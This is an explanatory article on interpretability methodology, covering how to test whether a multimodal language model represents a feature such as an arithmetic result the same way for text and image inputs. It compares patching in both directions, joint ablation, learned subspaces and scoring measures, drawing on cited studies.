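# Testing whether two inputs share an internal feature: patching in both directions and joint ablation

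## What it means for two inputs to share a feature, and how it is tested

A neural network processes an input in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a small piece of text or image). Interpretability researchers study how networks work internally. They look in activations for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents there, such as the language of a sentence or the value of a number.

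A sharing claim is the claim that a network represents a feature in the same way in two classes of input, or conditions, such as text prompts and images, or English and French. An engineer who has learned to monitor a feature in text can use the same tool to monitor it in images if the claim is true, but may miss it there if the claim is false.

Arithmetic is a convenient example because each problem has one right answer. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma4-12B-it, a model that accepts text and images, on additions and subtractions with numbers from 0 to 99, given either as typed text or as black print on a white picture. A typed 17 + 35 and a picture of 91 − 39 both have the answer 52. The model may represent 52 internally in the same way for both inputs, in two ways that share nothing until it outputs the answer, or in some way between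 these.

### Directions, subspaces and two ways to edit them

An activation is a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 3840 in Gemma4-12B-it. A direction is a vector of length one in the same space, and its dot product with $h$ is the activation's coordinate along that direction. Some features need only one direction, while others need several, which together span a subspace. A matrix $R$ with $k$ perpendicular unit columns describes a $k$-dimensional subspace. The vector $R^\top h$ lists the activation's coordinates in that subspace, and $RR^\top h$ is the part of the activation that lies inside it. Juan and colleagues used 22-dimensional subspaces at layer 43 of 48, at the last token position before the answer.

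Patching replaces an activation, or its part in a subspace, with the corresponding part from a run on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model, and the scheme carries over to subspaces. The researcher runs the donor input and saves its activation $h_d$, runs the recipient input and notes the answer, then runs the recipient again with its activation $h_r$ changed to

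$$h' = h_r + RR^\top (h_d - h_r).$$

Patching leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged. Transfer occurs when the recipient's behaviour moves towards what the donor's feature value predicts. For example, if the recipient is 17 + 14 and the donor's answer is 52, there is transfer if the patched recipient run produces 52 instead of 31. This kind of patching is sometimes called an interchange intervention.

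Ablation removes a feature's value without substituting the value from another input. The simplest form sets the coordinates in the subspace to zero, $h' = h - RR^\top h$; another sets them to their average over a dataset. The effect is measured as damage, the loss of performance on the task.

### Four meanings of "shared"

A toy network shows how much the word can cover. The network keeps track only of whether a number is odd or even, and marks this with +1 or −1 along some direction. Text and images could share the feature in any of these senses:

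- The same directions with the same code. Text and images both use direction $u$, and +1 means odd in both. Copying the coordinate from a text run into an image run installs the right parity.
- The same subspace with different codes. Both conditions use $u$, but +1 means odd in text and even in images. A swap along $u$ between two image runs still works. Copying from text into an image installs the opposite parity.
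- The same geometry in rotated coordinates. Text uses $u$ and images use a perpendicular direction $v$. Edits along $u$ do nothing to the image answer, but a rotation that turns $u$ into $v$ makes the text value usable there.
- Only a common output stage. The two conditions handle parity in unrelated ways until the last layers, where both raise the score of the same output word.

"The same geometry" means very little for two values but is a strong requirement for a hundred numbers. One fixed rotation has to turn the step from 52 to 71 in text into the step from 52 to 71 in images, and do the same for every other pair.

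The difference in codes matters when someone intervenes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a bug of this kind in an audit of sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into candidate features. The matching step took the absolute value of the cosine, so a feature and its negation counted as equally good matches. The effect of an edit along the matched direction depends on the sign, so the fix was to make the sign a required input to every steering test.

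For the number case, Juan and colleagues used subspace reuse: they found a subspace in one condition and patched along it in the other, taking both donor and recipient from the second condition. The borrowed subspace achieved on average 53.2% of what the second condition's own subspace achieved between text and image versions of the same operation, after subtracting a random baseline. A single common subspace should have scored much higher, so the result counts against the first two senses in the list. A high score would have been less conclusive, because reuse succeeds in the toy network whether or not text and images use the same sign, since donor and recipient always follow the same convention. Reuse can therefore establish a common subspace, but testing whether both conditions encode a value the same way requires copying the value across conditions.

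The same experiment supports the idea that the geometry is rotated between conditions. The researchers fitted a rotation and a single scale factor to map the change in coordinates from recipient to donor in one condition to the corresponding change in the other, then tested this mapping on held-out expressions. Recovery rose to 91.4%. Rotation alone gave 71.8%, scaling alone gave 0.6%, and a random rotation failed with or without scaling. The steps between numbers were about 0.65 times as large in images as in text.

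A common output stage is harder to rule out at layer 43, a few layers before the model prints a digit. Juan and colleagues split each subspace into 9 directions that affect the choice of the next digit and 13 that have no direct effect on it. For numbers with the same first digit, swapping the value in the 13 directions left that digit unchanged and redirected the second digit in 77.6% of cases. The shared geometry therefore encodes more than the next digit. It could still be preparation for output, because the model outputs the second digit one token later.

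Other work has found that inputs can start sharing a mechanism partway through the computation. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared text and image versions of five tasks, including counting and arithmetic, in three vision-language models. The text and image circuits, the small sets of components responsible for most of the models' performance on a task, had on average only 18% of their components in common. Swapping the parts that process the question or generate the answer between modalities largely preserved performance, but swapping the parts that process the picture or the list of words sharply reduced it. The claim that a model shares its counting mechanism between text and images would therefore hold for only some stages.

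### Why similarity scores and probes leave the question open

The cheapest way to look for sharing is to compare activations without editing them. One popular score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let the rows of $X$ be the activations for a set of items in condition A and the rows of $Y$ those for the same items in condition B, both with their means subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

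where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Now rotate every activation in condition B, so that $Y$ becomes $YQ$ with $Q^\top Q = I$. The numerator contains $Q^\top Y^\top X$ and the denominator $Q^\top Y^\top Y Q$, and multiplication by a rotation leaves the norm of both unchanged. The score stays exactly the same. It stays the same under a flip of sign as well, so CKA cannot tell the first three senses apart. Juan and colleagues make the same point about two other standard methods, representational similarity analysis and canonical correlation analysis, and add that any two tasks with the same output vocabulary will have correlated activations in late layers. That brings in the fourth sense too.

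High scores can also have causes unrelated to the feature. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used the same score, CKA, to compare different language models rather than two inputs to one model. Pairs of trained models scored 0.612, while pairs of randomly initialised models scored 0.864, even though they had learned nothing that could make them similar.

Even when two inputs have similar internal representations, the model's behaviour may depend on something else. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied relations such as "opposite of" in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended text in another language, and multiple choice. They ranked attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, first by using patching to find the heads that drive the answer, then by using representational similarity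 to find heads whose outputs group by concept regardless of format. In all four models, the two top-five lists shared no heads and the top-twenty lists shared at most four. Patching across formats still identified the heads on the patching list. In a 2026 study of number representations, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* found a comparable gap between layers. Patching had large effects at layers 5 and 8 but almost none at layers 16 to 27, where the geometry was clearest.

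A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a feature from activations. Separate probes for text and images can succeed under any of the four senses of sharing, so their success does not show which one holds. A probe trained on text and tested on images is more informative. In the toy network, it would fail if images used a perpendicular direction and give inverted answers if the sign were flipped. But it can also succeed because of a common output stage, or because of a redundant copy of the feature that the network does not use to produce its answer. Juan and colleagues saw this kind of transfer in text arithmetic, where a probe for the results of additions worked well on subtractions, and vice versa, although the periodic patterns for the two operations lay in only weakly aligned planes.

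*Use and usability* (2026), a review of the concept of representation across several disciplines, distinguishes information in a usable format from information that a system actually uses. Whether a system uses information depends on the information's causal role, and establishing a causal role requires an intervention.

### Denoising and noising

The usual terms for such interventions come from research on single behaviours. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not or gives a different answer. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the activation was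 necessary to maintain it. Nanda's *how to think about activation patching* (2023) drew the same distinction earlier, under the names causal tracing and resample ablation.

Noising and denoising can identify different components. In an example invented by Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies both the head and the neuron, because the answer fails without either. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves the second word wrong. The two tests can also disagree in real networks. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) ran both tests on each block of a model that takes in images and brightness measurements of galaxies.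 The results agreed for block 1 and disagreed for later blocks.

When the model shows the behaviour in both conditions, patching in either direction tests sufficiency. For example, the model does arithmetic on both a picture of 91 − 39 and a typed 17 + 14, so the picture is not a corrupted version of the typed sum. Copying the text value into the image run tests whether it suffices to produce 31 there, and copying the image value into the text run tests whether it suffices to produce 52. Both are denoising tests, with the donor and recipient exchanged. Nanda notes a similar symmetry for sentences in which a model has to supply the right one of two names. The clean and corrupted prompts can be swapped because both engage the same circuit with different names. It would therefore be wrong to label one direction of a text–image experiment "sufficiency" and the other "necessity", because neither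 direction tests necessity.

### The four measurements

For conditions A and B, the demanding standard for a sharing claim consists of four measurements:

1. Transfer from A to B: patch the feature from A into runs on B and see whether the answer follows.
2. Transfer from B to A: the same with the roles exchanged.
3. Damage to A: remove the proposed shared feature from runs on A and measure the loss on the task.
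4. Damage to B: remove the same feature from runs on B and measure the loss there.

Patching the feature from each input into the other tests whether it is sufficient for the behavior, and joint ablation, which removes it from both inputs, tests whether it is necessary. If the claim is that the inputs share a geometry up to a rotation, the researcher applies the fitted rotation before patching. Success is then evidence that they share a geometry without sharing directions.

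Each result holds for a particular site in the network, a particular set of inputs and a particular measure. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result does not cover behaviour outside the prompts used to produce it. Juan and colleagues kept only expressions that the model answered correctly in every format under comparison, so their figures do not cover the sums it gets wrong. The choice of measure can matter just as much. When Juan and colleagues patched only the 13 directions with no direct effect on the next digit, the model gave the donor's complete answer in only 3.2% to 6.4% of cases, but these directions redirected the second digit in 77.6% of cases when the first digit was the same. Calling directions "sufficient" is therefore incomplete without specifying what they are sufficient for and what else is in place.

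None of the four measurements can replace another. Transfer in one direction does not guarantee transfer in the other. In the number experiments, subspaces from images recovered 57.7% of the effect in text, but subspaces from text recovered only 33.4% in images. Transfer also does not guarantee that ablation will cause damage. A patch removes the recipient's value and installs a new one in the same step, so the model never runs without a value. For example, a network might store the number twice and use the second copy only when the first is missing. Patching the first copy would then change the answer every time, but ablating it would do no harm.

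A drop in performance after ablation does not show which value the removed directions carried. Some directions may encode only that the prompt calls for a number. Removing them could ruin performance on both text and images, even though activations along them are the same for 31 and 52, so patching them would not change the answer. Joint ablation alone would make such directions look like a shared representation of number.

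Ablation may fail to remove the feature. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation that holds a value twice, $h = (y, y)$. Deleting the first coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still recover $y$. If later layers use the second coordinate, task performance does not drop, even though the network depends on $y$. In trained models, Jiang removed the direction a probe had used, and a refitted probe regained the original accuracy in every case he checked. Unchanged performance is therefore evidence against necessity only if the ablation removed the information.

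The word "ablation" also covers experiments that do not measure damage. When Juan and colleagues removed the digit-output directions from their subspaces, the success rate of swaps within each condition fell from between 0.695 and 0.865 to below 0.01. Removing these directions made the patch smaller but left the recipient's own values in them unchanged. The drop therefore shows how much a swap depends on those directions, but not how well the model would add and subtract without them.

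## Patching in both directions: choosing inputs, running the patch and scoring it

To measure transfer from A to B and from B to A, the researcher runs the same procedure twice, swapping the roles of A and B. Each run uses pairs of inputs. The researcher estimates a candidate subspace on one part of the data, patches along it on another part, and scores the answers against those obtained by patching along the recipient condition's own subspace.

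### Choosing the pairs

The donor and the recipient need different values of the feature. If both have the answer 52, the patched run should give 52 whether the value transferred or the patch did nothing. Such pairs are useful as a control but are not evidence of transfer. The two answers should also differ in their first token, unless the score covers the whole answer. If the donor's answer is 57 and the recipient's is 52, scoring only the first digit would count a patch with no effect as a success, because both answers start with 5.

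A feature with many values is a stricter test than a feature with two. If a patch only scrambles the recipient's value, the model will still give the donor's answer about half the time when the options are "odd" and "even", but only about once in a hundred times when the answers range from 0 to 99.

When a patch might carry several properties of a prompt, the donor and recipient should differ in all of them, so that the answer shows which ones moved. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched between word-translation prompts in the language model Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, the donor prompt asked for a translation of "book" from German into Italian, and the recipient prompt asked for a translation of "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers made sure that no two possible answers began with the same token, so they could distinguish all four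 combinations of concept and output language. PatPatches at the last token of the prompt in layers 0 to 11 left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. Patches in layers 12 to 16 gave "lemon" in Italian, and later ones gave "book" in Italian. The output language therefore moved at earlier layers than the concept did, which the experiment could not have shown if both prompts had called for Chinese. The scoring also accepted synonyms, so "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" all counted as French for "shop".

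Both inputs in a pair should be of a kind the model ordinarily handles. Zhang and Nanda made the second prompt either by adding random noise to the key words or by swapping in a similar word, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. When they patched GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swapping. In a test of sharing, the other condition already supplies natural inputs to patch from, so there is no reason to use noise.

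The list of pairs should be fixed before the experiment. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms and variables in language models, assigns each input its counterfactual partner in advance, because the partner partly defines the task. For example, replacing a name in a sentence with a random name tests something different from swapping two names already in it. For a sharing claim, one list of value pairs can serve all four combinations: text into text, image into image, text into image and image into text. The scores within and between conditions then come from the same problems.

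*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), which studies how much of a patching effect comes from the method itself, also uses test sets in which every pair appears a second time with donor and recipient exchanged (its mirror). Mirrors remove the advantage of a patch that pushes every answer upwards, which would otherwise look successful if the donors happened to have the larger numbers.

The test should include only inputs that the model answers correctly in both conditions. If the model misreads a picture of 91 − 39 as 91 − 89, its activation may correctly represent 2, the answer to the misread problem, so a failure to transfer 52 would not be evidence against a shared feature. Juan and colleagues also used this filter, but it can remove many inputs. In the tests by Mueller and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B solved 96% of additions, but Qwen-2.5 0.5B solved only 37%, so filtering for the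 smaller model would leave a minority of the sums, probably the easy ones.

Requirements for patching can rule out more than half of the candidate input pairs, as happened in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026). The study used words with two senses, such as "bank" and "mouse", each in a pair of sentences that call for different senses. For patching, both sentences had to have the same token layout and produce clearly different next-word predictions. This meant a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence above 1.0, where 0 means identical probability distributions, and an overlap below 0.4 between the most likely next tokens. Depending on the model, 66 to 86 of the 190 pairs with unrelated senses met these requirements, as did 25 to 36 of the 97 pairs with related senses.

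### Choosing the position and layer

The patched position has to play the same role in both conditions. The token for the first operand in a typed sum, for example, has no counterpart in a picture of the sum. Juan and colleagues patched the last position before the answer, which follows the complete problem in both formats. When a word spans several tokens, researchers usually patch the last one, because the model has processed the whole word by then.

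Even when the positions match, the words that set the feature's value must come at or before the patched position. Scott and colleagues give "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" as an example of parallel sentences. All three of their models process text from left to right, so the activation at "bank" is identical in the two sentences, and patching it would change nothing.

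A successful patch near the output is weak evidence that two inputs share a feature. After the last layer, at the position where the model predicts the next token, only a normalisation and the conversion to token scores remain. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying the whole activation there reproduces the donor's output exactly, no matter how the network arrived at it. When Scott and colleagues patched whole activations for pairs with unrelated senses, the overlap between the ten likeliest tokens in the patched run and in the donor run rose from between 0.23 and 0.34 in early layers to about 0.95 in late ones. This rise is guaranteed if the prediction comes from the patched position. The early figures may reflect no transfer at all, because the selection rule allowed an overlap of up to 0.4 before any patch.

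At an earlier position, a patch in a late layer can fail for the opposite reason. Dumas and colleagues also patched at the last token of the word to be translated, starting at some layer and continuing through all later ones. The model output the donor's concept when the patch started in layers 0 to 15, but not when it started in layer 16 or later. Presumably, the model had by then moved the concept to the position where it would write the answer. Patching at a single layer can therefore produce a misleading failure as well as a misleading success. A sweep over layers on validation data shows where the value is available in each condition, and the final test can then use one layer chosen in advance.

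### Splitting the data

The researcher should estimate the subspace on one set of inputs, choose settings such as its dimension on a second, and measure transfer on a third. Juan and colleagues split their expressions 70/15/15 and then formed pairs within each part. Splitting before pairing prevents an expression such as 17 + 35 from appearing with one partner in training and another in the test.

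Splitting the data by expression still leaves the same values in both training and test. There are 5,050 additions of whole numbers with results from 0 to 99, and 53 of them give 52, so nearly every result in the test set will also appear in training. This is acceptable if the claim is about a subspace that carries these hundred values. To support the claim that the network has a general geometry of number, some values should be held out of training entirely, because otherwise a method could succeed by learning each value separately. Mueller and colleagues apply the same idea to their task with names, using a private test set that contains names and objects found nowhere in the public data.

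### Finding a candidate without building in the answer

The simplest candidate is a difference of means. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average activations for two values of the feature, the candidate direction is

$$r = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\lVert m_1 - m_0\rVert}.$$

For a feature with many values, the researcher can average the activations for each value and take the leading principal components of those averages. This method does not use patching results, so it cannot adjust the direction to produce the desired answer. However, the components also capture any other differences between the groups of inputs. For example, additions with large results also have larger operands on average, so a direction that separates large from small results partly separates large from small operands. Matching the operands across groups reduces this problem.

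Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns the subspace instead. It rotates the activation into new coordinates, replaces some of them with the donor's values, and then reverses the rotation before the network continues its run. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, to make the patched runs give the predicted answers. The share of patched runs that do so is the interchange intervention accuracy.

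DAS uses the donor's answer as its training signal, so the answer can leak into the test. It searches for any subspace that raises the score of the right token, whether or not the network normally carries the feature there. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one way this can happen, in which a learned direction combines a part that varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output with a "dormant" part that affects the output but hardly varies between ordinary inputs. The first part supplies the donor's value and the second uses it to change the output, although the unpatched network uses neither part for this purpose.

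A two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz makes this concrete. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between donor and recipient activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output score, which gives the change in the score for a small step in each coordinate. To first order, patching along a unit direction $d$ changes the score by

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

Copying the whole activation changes the output by $w^\top\Delta$, and the effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to this total. Suppose $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (0,1)$. The inputs differ only in the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second, so copying everything has no effect. But patching along the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, $d = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, has an effect of 0.5, because it changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. If $w = (1,1)$ instead,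 copying everything has an effect of 1, but patching along the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ has an effect of 1.207, because the perpendicular direction has an effect of $-0.207$.

The excess is common in real models. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, published DAS scores are a median of two to three times those for copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped six small models and found 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region where copying the whole activation had no clear positive effect. DAS had a clear positive effect at 4,300 of them. In one film review, a direction learned at a single word in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B achieved 0.86 of the effect of replacing the entire input. Copying the whole activation at that word achieved 0.10, even in the most favourable setting.

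Most of this excess disappeared when they changed the training objective from "make the donor's answer likely" to "match the effect of copying the whole activation". Plain differences of means also stayed close to the whole-activation effect. A researcher who wants a learned subspace can therefore use the second objective, or at least report the whole-activation effect at the same site beside the learned one. If the candidate's effect is larger than the whole activation's, the surplus should not count as extra evidence. If the whole activation has no effect, the candidate's success is no evidence that the network uses the site. To measure the whole activation's full effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz patch the activation both alone and together with another part of the sentence, because two words may carry the feature jointly.

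More flexible search methods make the leak worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) replaced the rotation in DAS with non-linear maps and reached an interchange accuracy of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), from a competition based on the MIB benchmark, reports substantial gains in locating variables with non-linear methods. Those gains are hard to interpret without a similar test on random networks.

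Sparse autoencoders are a third source of candidates. They are trained without labels or patches, so the leak can occur only when the researcher selects features. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, and if the researcher tries them all on the test pairs and reports the best, some will have done well by chance. The researcher should therefore select features on the training split. Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons for locating variables and that DAS was best. But they ranked methods by whether patches produced the predicted answers, which is also the objective DAS is trained on, so the result does not settle which method comes closest to the features the network uses.

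A sharing test can also leak if the subspace is trained on the same kind of transfer it is tested on. If a subspace is trained on patches from text into images, success on new pairs shows that training can find a subspace that transfers between the two. Training the subspace on text alone and then testing it on images gives stronger evidence of sharing, because the subspace was not trained to work on images.

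### Two patches that answer different questions

The patch for a candidate $R$ is the one given earlier, $h' = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_d - R^\top h_b)$, where $h_b$ here is the recipient's activation. Many papers call the recipient the base. The model then continues from $h'$ and writes its complete answer. The formula does not specify which condition each activation comes from, so it is the same for two tests that readers often confuse.

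| Test | Donor | Recipient | Subspace | What success supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value insertion, A into B | A | B | A's, or one proposed for both | B can use A's value as it stands |
| Subspace reuse, A to B | B | B | A's | B's value lies in A's subspace |

Suppose the network stores parity along the same direction in text and images, but with different values. The coordinate is −1 for even and +1 for odd in text, and +1 for even and +3 for odd in images. Subspace reuse works, because copying the coordinate from an odd picture into an even one raises it from +1 to +3 and so changes the parity from even to odd. Value insertion fails, because the text coordinate for odd is +1, which is the image coordinate for even.

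An offset like this is a less serious difference than a reversed sign, and the researcher can remove it by transferring differences instead of positions. In the example, odd minus even is 2 in both conditions. The general version takes a donor and a matching recipient from A, measures the step between them in A's subspace, converts it with a map $M$ if the coordinates differ, and applies it in B:

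$$h_B' = h_{b,B} + R_B\,M\,R_A^\top (h_{d,A} - h_{b,A}).$$

The matching recipient in A has the same feature value as the recipient in B. If $M$ is the identity and the patch uses the same subspace for both conditions, success means that the conditions share directions and a code for changes, not just a geometry. A fitted map must be fitted on training data. A report should also state whether it used positions or differences, because the two can give opposite results for the same network.

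Averaging donors over many conditions makes value insertion a more demanding test. In their second experiment, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for a concept over prompts with different pairs of languages and inserted the average into a prompt with yet another pair. Translation improved, although the average should have been a useless mixture if each language had its own code. The improvement could also have come from averaging several prompts, which removes noise unrelated to language. Averaging the same number of prompts from one language pair would separate the two explanations. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses the same design to follow shared concepts through the training of a multilingual model, with donors from several language pairs and a recipient that differs in both the concept and the languages.

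### Normalised recovery

A raw success rate mixes two things: how well the borrowed value or subspace works, and how easy it is to steer the recipient condition at all. Juan and colleagues separate them by dividing by the result for the recipient's own subspace. Write $s$ for the share of patched runs that give the donor's answer. Then the normalised recovery from A into B is

$$\tau_{A\to B} = \frac{s(A\to B) - s(\text{random}\to B)}{s(B\to B) - s(\text{random}\to B)}.$$

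A value of 0 means A's subspace does no better than a random one, and 1 means it does as well as B's own. The formula was designed for subspace reuse but works equally well for value insertion, where $s(A\to B)$ is the success rate of inserted values.

Take an invented experiment in which the raw success rate is 0.50 in both directions and a random subspace scores 0.05. The native subspace scores 0.80 in B and 0.60 in A. Then

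$$\tau_{A\to B} = \frac{0.50-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 0.60, \qquad \tau_{B\to A} = \frac{0.50-0.05}{0.60-0.05} \approx 0.82.$$

Patches into A produce most of the effect that any patch along A's own subspace can, but patches into B fall well short of the effect possible there. Transfer is therefore not symmetric, even though the raw scores are the same in both directions.

The random baseline should be a fair comparison. A random 22-dimensional subspace of a 3,840-dimensional activation contains on average only 0.6% of the squared length of the difference between donor and recipient, so patching along it changes almost nothing. Juan and colleagues drew random subspaces from the directions in which the recipient condition's activations vary most. They kept the dimension and the test pairs the same. This baseline is harder to beat, so the same raw score gives lower recovery.

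Any problem with the native score also affects recovery. If B's own subspace came from DAS and part of its success is due to the training objective, the denominator is too large and recovery comes out too low. A's subspace may be inflated in the same way when used in B, which raises the numerator. The two errors need not cancel, so the whole-activation effect is worth reporting here too. If the native subspace barely beats the random one, the ratio is too sensitive to be useful. With a native score of 0.10 and a random score of 0.05, one percentage point of raw success changes recovery by 0.20.

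The invented figures also need error bars. With 128 test pairs, the 95% interval around a raw rate of 0.50 is roughly ±0.09. Even if the other scores were exact, recovery would be 0.60 ± 0.12 into B and 0.82 ± 0.16 into A, so the intervals overlap. A better way to calculate the intervals is to resample the pairs repeatedly, keeping each with its mirror, and recompute the whole ratio every time. Learned subspaces also vary with the random starting point of training, so the researcher should train several in each condition and test every combination.

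### Answer flips, logit difference and divergence

The success rate in these formulas counts answer flips, the cases where the patched model writes the donor's answer. Flips are easy to understand and require the donor's answer to beat every alternative, but they don't show how far the scores fall short of that threshold or exceed it. In 317 of the cases that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured just before the output, both DAS and the whole-activation copy got every test pair right, although DAS moved the scores further.

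The logit difference is a graded measure. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. With $y_d$ for the donor's answer and $y_b$ for the recipient's, let $\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(y_d) - \mathrm{logit}(y_b)$. Zhang and Nanda normalise its change as

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{recipient}}},$$

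so that 0 means no movement and 1 means the level of the donor run. They prefer it to probability partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. Between conditions, the donor's level needs care. A model may be more confident about typed sums than about pictures, so a text value that works perfectly in an image may still not reach the text level. An unpatched image with the donor's answer gives a fairer upper reference. The logit difference also ignores every third answer: 52 can overtake 31 while the model writes 71.

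Scott and colleagues used a score that takes in the whole distribution over next tokens. If $P_{\text{patched}}$, $P_{\text{recipient}}$ and $P_{\text{donor}}$ are the three distributions, their swap effectiveness is

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{patched}}\,\|\,P_{\text{recipient}})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{patched}}\,\|\,P_{\text{donor}})}.$$

It compares how far the patched run has moved from the recipient with how far it still is from the donor. (They describe the denominator in words as the divergence between the two unpatched runs, but their values in the hundreds fit the formula, not that description.)

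The three measures behave very differently on the same data. In another invented example, the recipient run gives 31 a probability of 0.90, gives 52 a probability of 0.01 and leaves 0.09 for everything else. The donor run has the first two probabilities reversed. Treating all other answers as one group, three possible patched runs score as follows:

| Patched P(52) | Patched P(31) | Answer flips? | Normalised logit difference | Swap effectiveness |
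|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 | no | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 0.46 | 0.39 | yes | 0.52 | 1.26 |
| 0.89 | 0.02 | yes | 0.92 | about 1,000 |

Between the first two rows, a tiny improvement changes the answer-flip result from failure to success. Swap effectiveness is nearly the same in those rows but becomes very large in the last row, because its denominator approaches zero. Scott and colleagues report median values of several hundred to over a thousand for late layers. These values therefore mean that the patched distributions were very close to the donors', not that the patches were hundreds of times more effective. Swap effectiveness is good for detecting near-complete replacement but is a poor measure of how much of a feature two conditions share. It also rises when a patch copies other properties that affect the next token.

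For number-like features, the best main score is how often the model writes the donor's complete answer in free generation. The logit difference can supplement this score by showing partial movement toward that answer. For features with no single right answer, such as the sense of a word, comparing distributions may be the only option, and the result then needs a baseline from unpatched runs.

Scott and colleagues patched in both directions and found nearly equal effects, with overlaps of 0.97 and 0.96 in GPT-2's late layers. This symmetry shows that each activation carries the sense of its own sentence. It is not evidence that two conditions share a feature, because the two sentences in each pair differ in the feature itself and belong to the same condition, English text.

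### Why success in one direction is too weak

The clearest demonstration comes from comparing separate networks. In model stitching, a trained matrix converts one network's activations into inputs for another's later layers. If the second network still performs well, researchers have often concluded that the two work similarly. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) compared one-way stitching with a method that patches in both directions.

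The networks in this comparison were small recurrent ones, which update a single activation after each token. Each network received between 1 and 20 items and then had to output the same number of response tokens. Model Alignment Search learns one matrix per network, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, each a rotation with a scale factor. The matrices place the information that matters for behaviour in the first $k$ coordinates. A patch from network 2 into network 1 replaces these coordinates and leaves the rest alone:

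$$h_1' = Q_1^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_1h_1 + D\,Q_2h_2\big],$$

where $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training covers patches from 1 into 2, from 2 into 1, and between two runs of the same network. Patches within a network matter because they put pressure on each matrix to separate the coordinates that network uses from those it does not.

One-way stitching was almost perfect with a rank-2 matrix, which passes only two dimensions of information between the networks. The two-way method needed about 4 dimensions, as did DAS within a single network. Stitching therefore used fewer dimensions than the networks' behaviour seemed to require.

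Grant explains this by showing what a stitching matrix can do. Each coordinate it delivers to the receiving network is a weighted sum of all the donor's coordinates, including ones that have no effect on the donor's behaviour. Suppose network 1 uses coordinate $c$ to count and also has a coordinate $u$ that varies with the count but influences nothing. A matrix can map $u$ to the coordinate that network 2 uses for counting, and network 2 will then produce the right number of responses. In the reverse direction, writing network 2's count into $u$ doesn't change network 1's behaviour, so the supposed correspondence fails.

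The rank is also low because stitching replaces the receiving network's whole activation, so the matrix has to produce only one workable activation for each output. A patch in Model Alignment Search keeps the rest of the recipient's activation and has to work with it. The gap between 2 and 4 dimensions therefore reflects this difference as well as the effect of patching in one direction rather than both. The gap was measured in small networks on a counting task.

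In a further experiment that better isolates the effect of direction, Grant trained the matrices without any patches into one of the two networks, as a researcher would have to do if that network were a brain known only from recordings. Patches into the other network still worked, but patches into the excluded one did not reach high accuracy. Improving them required an additional objective that pulled the patched activation towards recorded activations with the right count.

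*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) addresses the weakness with a different test. Earlier work had shown that image classifiers trained to use different visual cues can be stitched together successfully. The new test generates strange-looking images that the first network represents almost exactly like ordinary ones, fits the stitching layer on those images, and then evaluates it on ordinary ones. If the second network depends on distinctions that the first ignores, the fit is worse. On this test, the networks trained to use different cues no longer looked alike. The test examines what the first network discards, so it differs from patching in reverse, but it also shows that a one-way map can succeed when two networks do the task differently.

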